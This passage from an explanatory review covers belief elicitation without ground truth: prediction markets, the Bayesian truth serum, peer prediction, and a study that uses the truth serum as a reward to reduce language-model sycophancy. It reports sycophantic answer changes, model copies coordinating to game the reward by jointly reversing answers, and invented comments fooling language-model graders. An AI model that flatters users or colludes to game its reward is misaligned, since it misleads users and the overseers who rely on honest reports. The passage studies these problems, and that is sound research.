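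The argument holds only if the final forecaster is honest and knows more than the earlier ones. If traders expect the last price to follow a rumor, they earn the most by forecasting the rumor. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, is skeptical of the simpler approach of settling an ordinary market at its final price, because such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. The survey discusses a market on scientific replications that predicted 75% of the results correctly, and that the organizers settled in this way. The traders had expected to be paid according to real outcomes, however, so the market's success is little evidence that markets work when traders know outcomes won't affect their payments.

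### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the respondents predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / average predicted share).

The average here is a geometric mean. Each respondent also gets a prediction score, which is highest when the predicted shares match the actual ones.

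Suppose ten people answer a true-or-false question and all predict that 80% will say "true", but only six do. Those six earn ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29, for their answers, and the four who said "false" earn ln(0.4/0.2), or +0.69. All ten also lose 0.10 because their prediction was inaccurate. "False" scores higher because it was more common than predicted, even though a majority vote would have chosen "true".

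Honest answers earn a higher expected score because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. In the plumber example, a satisfied customer expects 87% of customers to be satisfied, but knows that dissatisfied customers will predict only 39%, so she expects the average prediction to be too low. With many honest customers, she expects an information score of 0.07 for a good review and −0.38 for a bad one. A dissatisfied customer expects 0.25 for a bad review and −0.70 for a good one.

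### Training a model with the truth serum

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the habit of adapting an answer to what the user seems to believe. The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true-or-false questions to which they added a user's opinion. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a predicted percentage, and these responses served as the group of respondents. The reward never used the correct answers.

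On 100 test questions, training with the truth serum reduced the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by 2 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers instead reduced the share of changed answers to 5%. Ordinary training on examples with correct answers reduced it to 1% and used about one-eightieth of the computing power, so the truth serum makes most sense when correct answers are hard to get.

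The effect was much weaker on other models. With the ordinary prompt, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models changed their answers slightly more often after training, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance. Phi-3 improved, but only when the researchers used the correct answers to choose a version saved before the model began giving the same answer with and without the opinion. When a user kept pushing back in conversation, all five models held their position longer, three of them significantly longer. Each experiment had only one training run.

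It is also unclear whether the truth serum reduced sycophancy through its information score, as the theory predicts. Training on that score alone made the model give the same answer to every question. Training on the prediction score alone, which doesn't depend on the model's own answer, cut sycophancy by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that this reduction may be due to the prompt, which stated that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward. A related method with a stronger guarantee of honesty for small groups did not reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues' proofs also compare expected scores before GRPO divides them by their spread, which can change which report scores best (section 4).

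### What copies of a model share

Peer prediction usually assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs, which is doubtful for people or for models from different developers. Copies of one model meet this assumption almost automatically, but they also share mistakes. If all 64 responses are wrong and predict that the others will be wrong in the same way, each earns 0, and the reward does not push the model toward the truth. Mytsyk and colleagues accept this limit because their reward is meant to elicit what the model believes and would leave a false belief in place.

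Using models from different companies gives limited help because they tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on questions from one large benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and more accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of those questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors weaken prediction markets in the same way (see section 7).

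A peer-prediction rule, which pays for predicting other reports, also rewards shared mistakes and easy clues that everyone can see, because both help to predict those reports. For example, two graders who judge essays by their length may agree more reliably than two who read them. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, for a wide range of peer-prediction rules, combining peer prediction with random checks requires at least as many checks as using random checks alone before honest work pays better than relying on the easy clue. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) calls this potentially a very strong criticism, since such clues are common in practice. A principal who can make a few random checks may do better without peer prediction.

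Copies can also coordinate without communicating, because the same weights produce all of their answers. Jurca and Faltings consider it clearly impossible to protect against collusion when one strategic agent controls every identity. The truth serum limits what copies can gain by colluding, since Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group no shared way of answering earns a higher information score than honesty. However, copies earn the same score if they all say the opposite of what they believe and predict the others' answers accordingly. The researchers expect training to stay on the honest side because the model starts there, and any mixture of honest and reversed answers scores lower than either one alone.

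### Scoring written reports

Developers often ask a language model to grade reports written in prose, and a strategic writer can exploit this. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that when language models grade students' reviews of one another's homework, invented comments may receive a higher expected score. If the grader gives credit for each point that matches the instructor's review and takes little off for false ones, a student can earn credit by listing common mistakes without reading the homework.

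Lu and colleagues turn the text into separate claims and grade each one with a proper scoring rule. A language model first lists the points that instructors raise about an assignment, such as an error in the first step of a proof. It then records whether the student's review agrees, disagrees or is silent on each point. Suppose 25% of the proofs contain that error. Under one rule they describe, a student who reports the error scores 1 if it is there and 1/3 if it is not, while a student who says nothing about it scores 1/2. A student who hasn't read the proof expects 1/2 either way, so inventing the error gains nothing. A student who has read it and is 60% sure of the error expects 0.73 from reporting it. The researchers choose among proper rules to match the instructor's own grades as closely as possible. The guarantee of honesty assumes that the language model reads the reviews correctly.

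That method still needs an instructor's review. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this by having a language model estimate how well one review predicts another, much as Qiu and colleagues do with answers. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) found that scores based on shared information were harder to manipulate than a model's judgment of quality. Given a pair of faithful texts and a pair with a problematic one, however, the scores ranked the two pairs correctly only 64% to 77% of the time.

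In *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models*, Della Penna (2024) lets a language model combine people's reports and set the payments. If there is no outcome, the model pays people according to how consistent their reports are with each other. In one example, three people have clues about one yes-or-no fact, three have clues about another, and the question is whether the two facts differ. No single clue helps answer that question, so nobody would trade on their clue in an ordinary prediction market, but a language model could combine all six. Della Penna expects the answer to be right with high probability. However, each clue is correct only two-thirds of the time, so even a perfect combination would be right about 62% of the time. The proof that people will report honestly assumes that the model can spot any false report by comparing it with the other, truthful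 ones. If all six people told the same false story, their reports would be consistent and the model would pay them for it.
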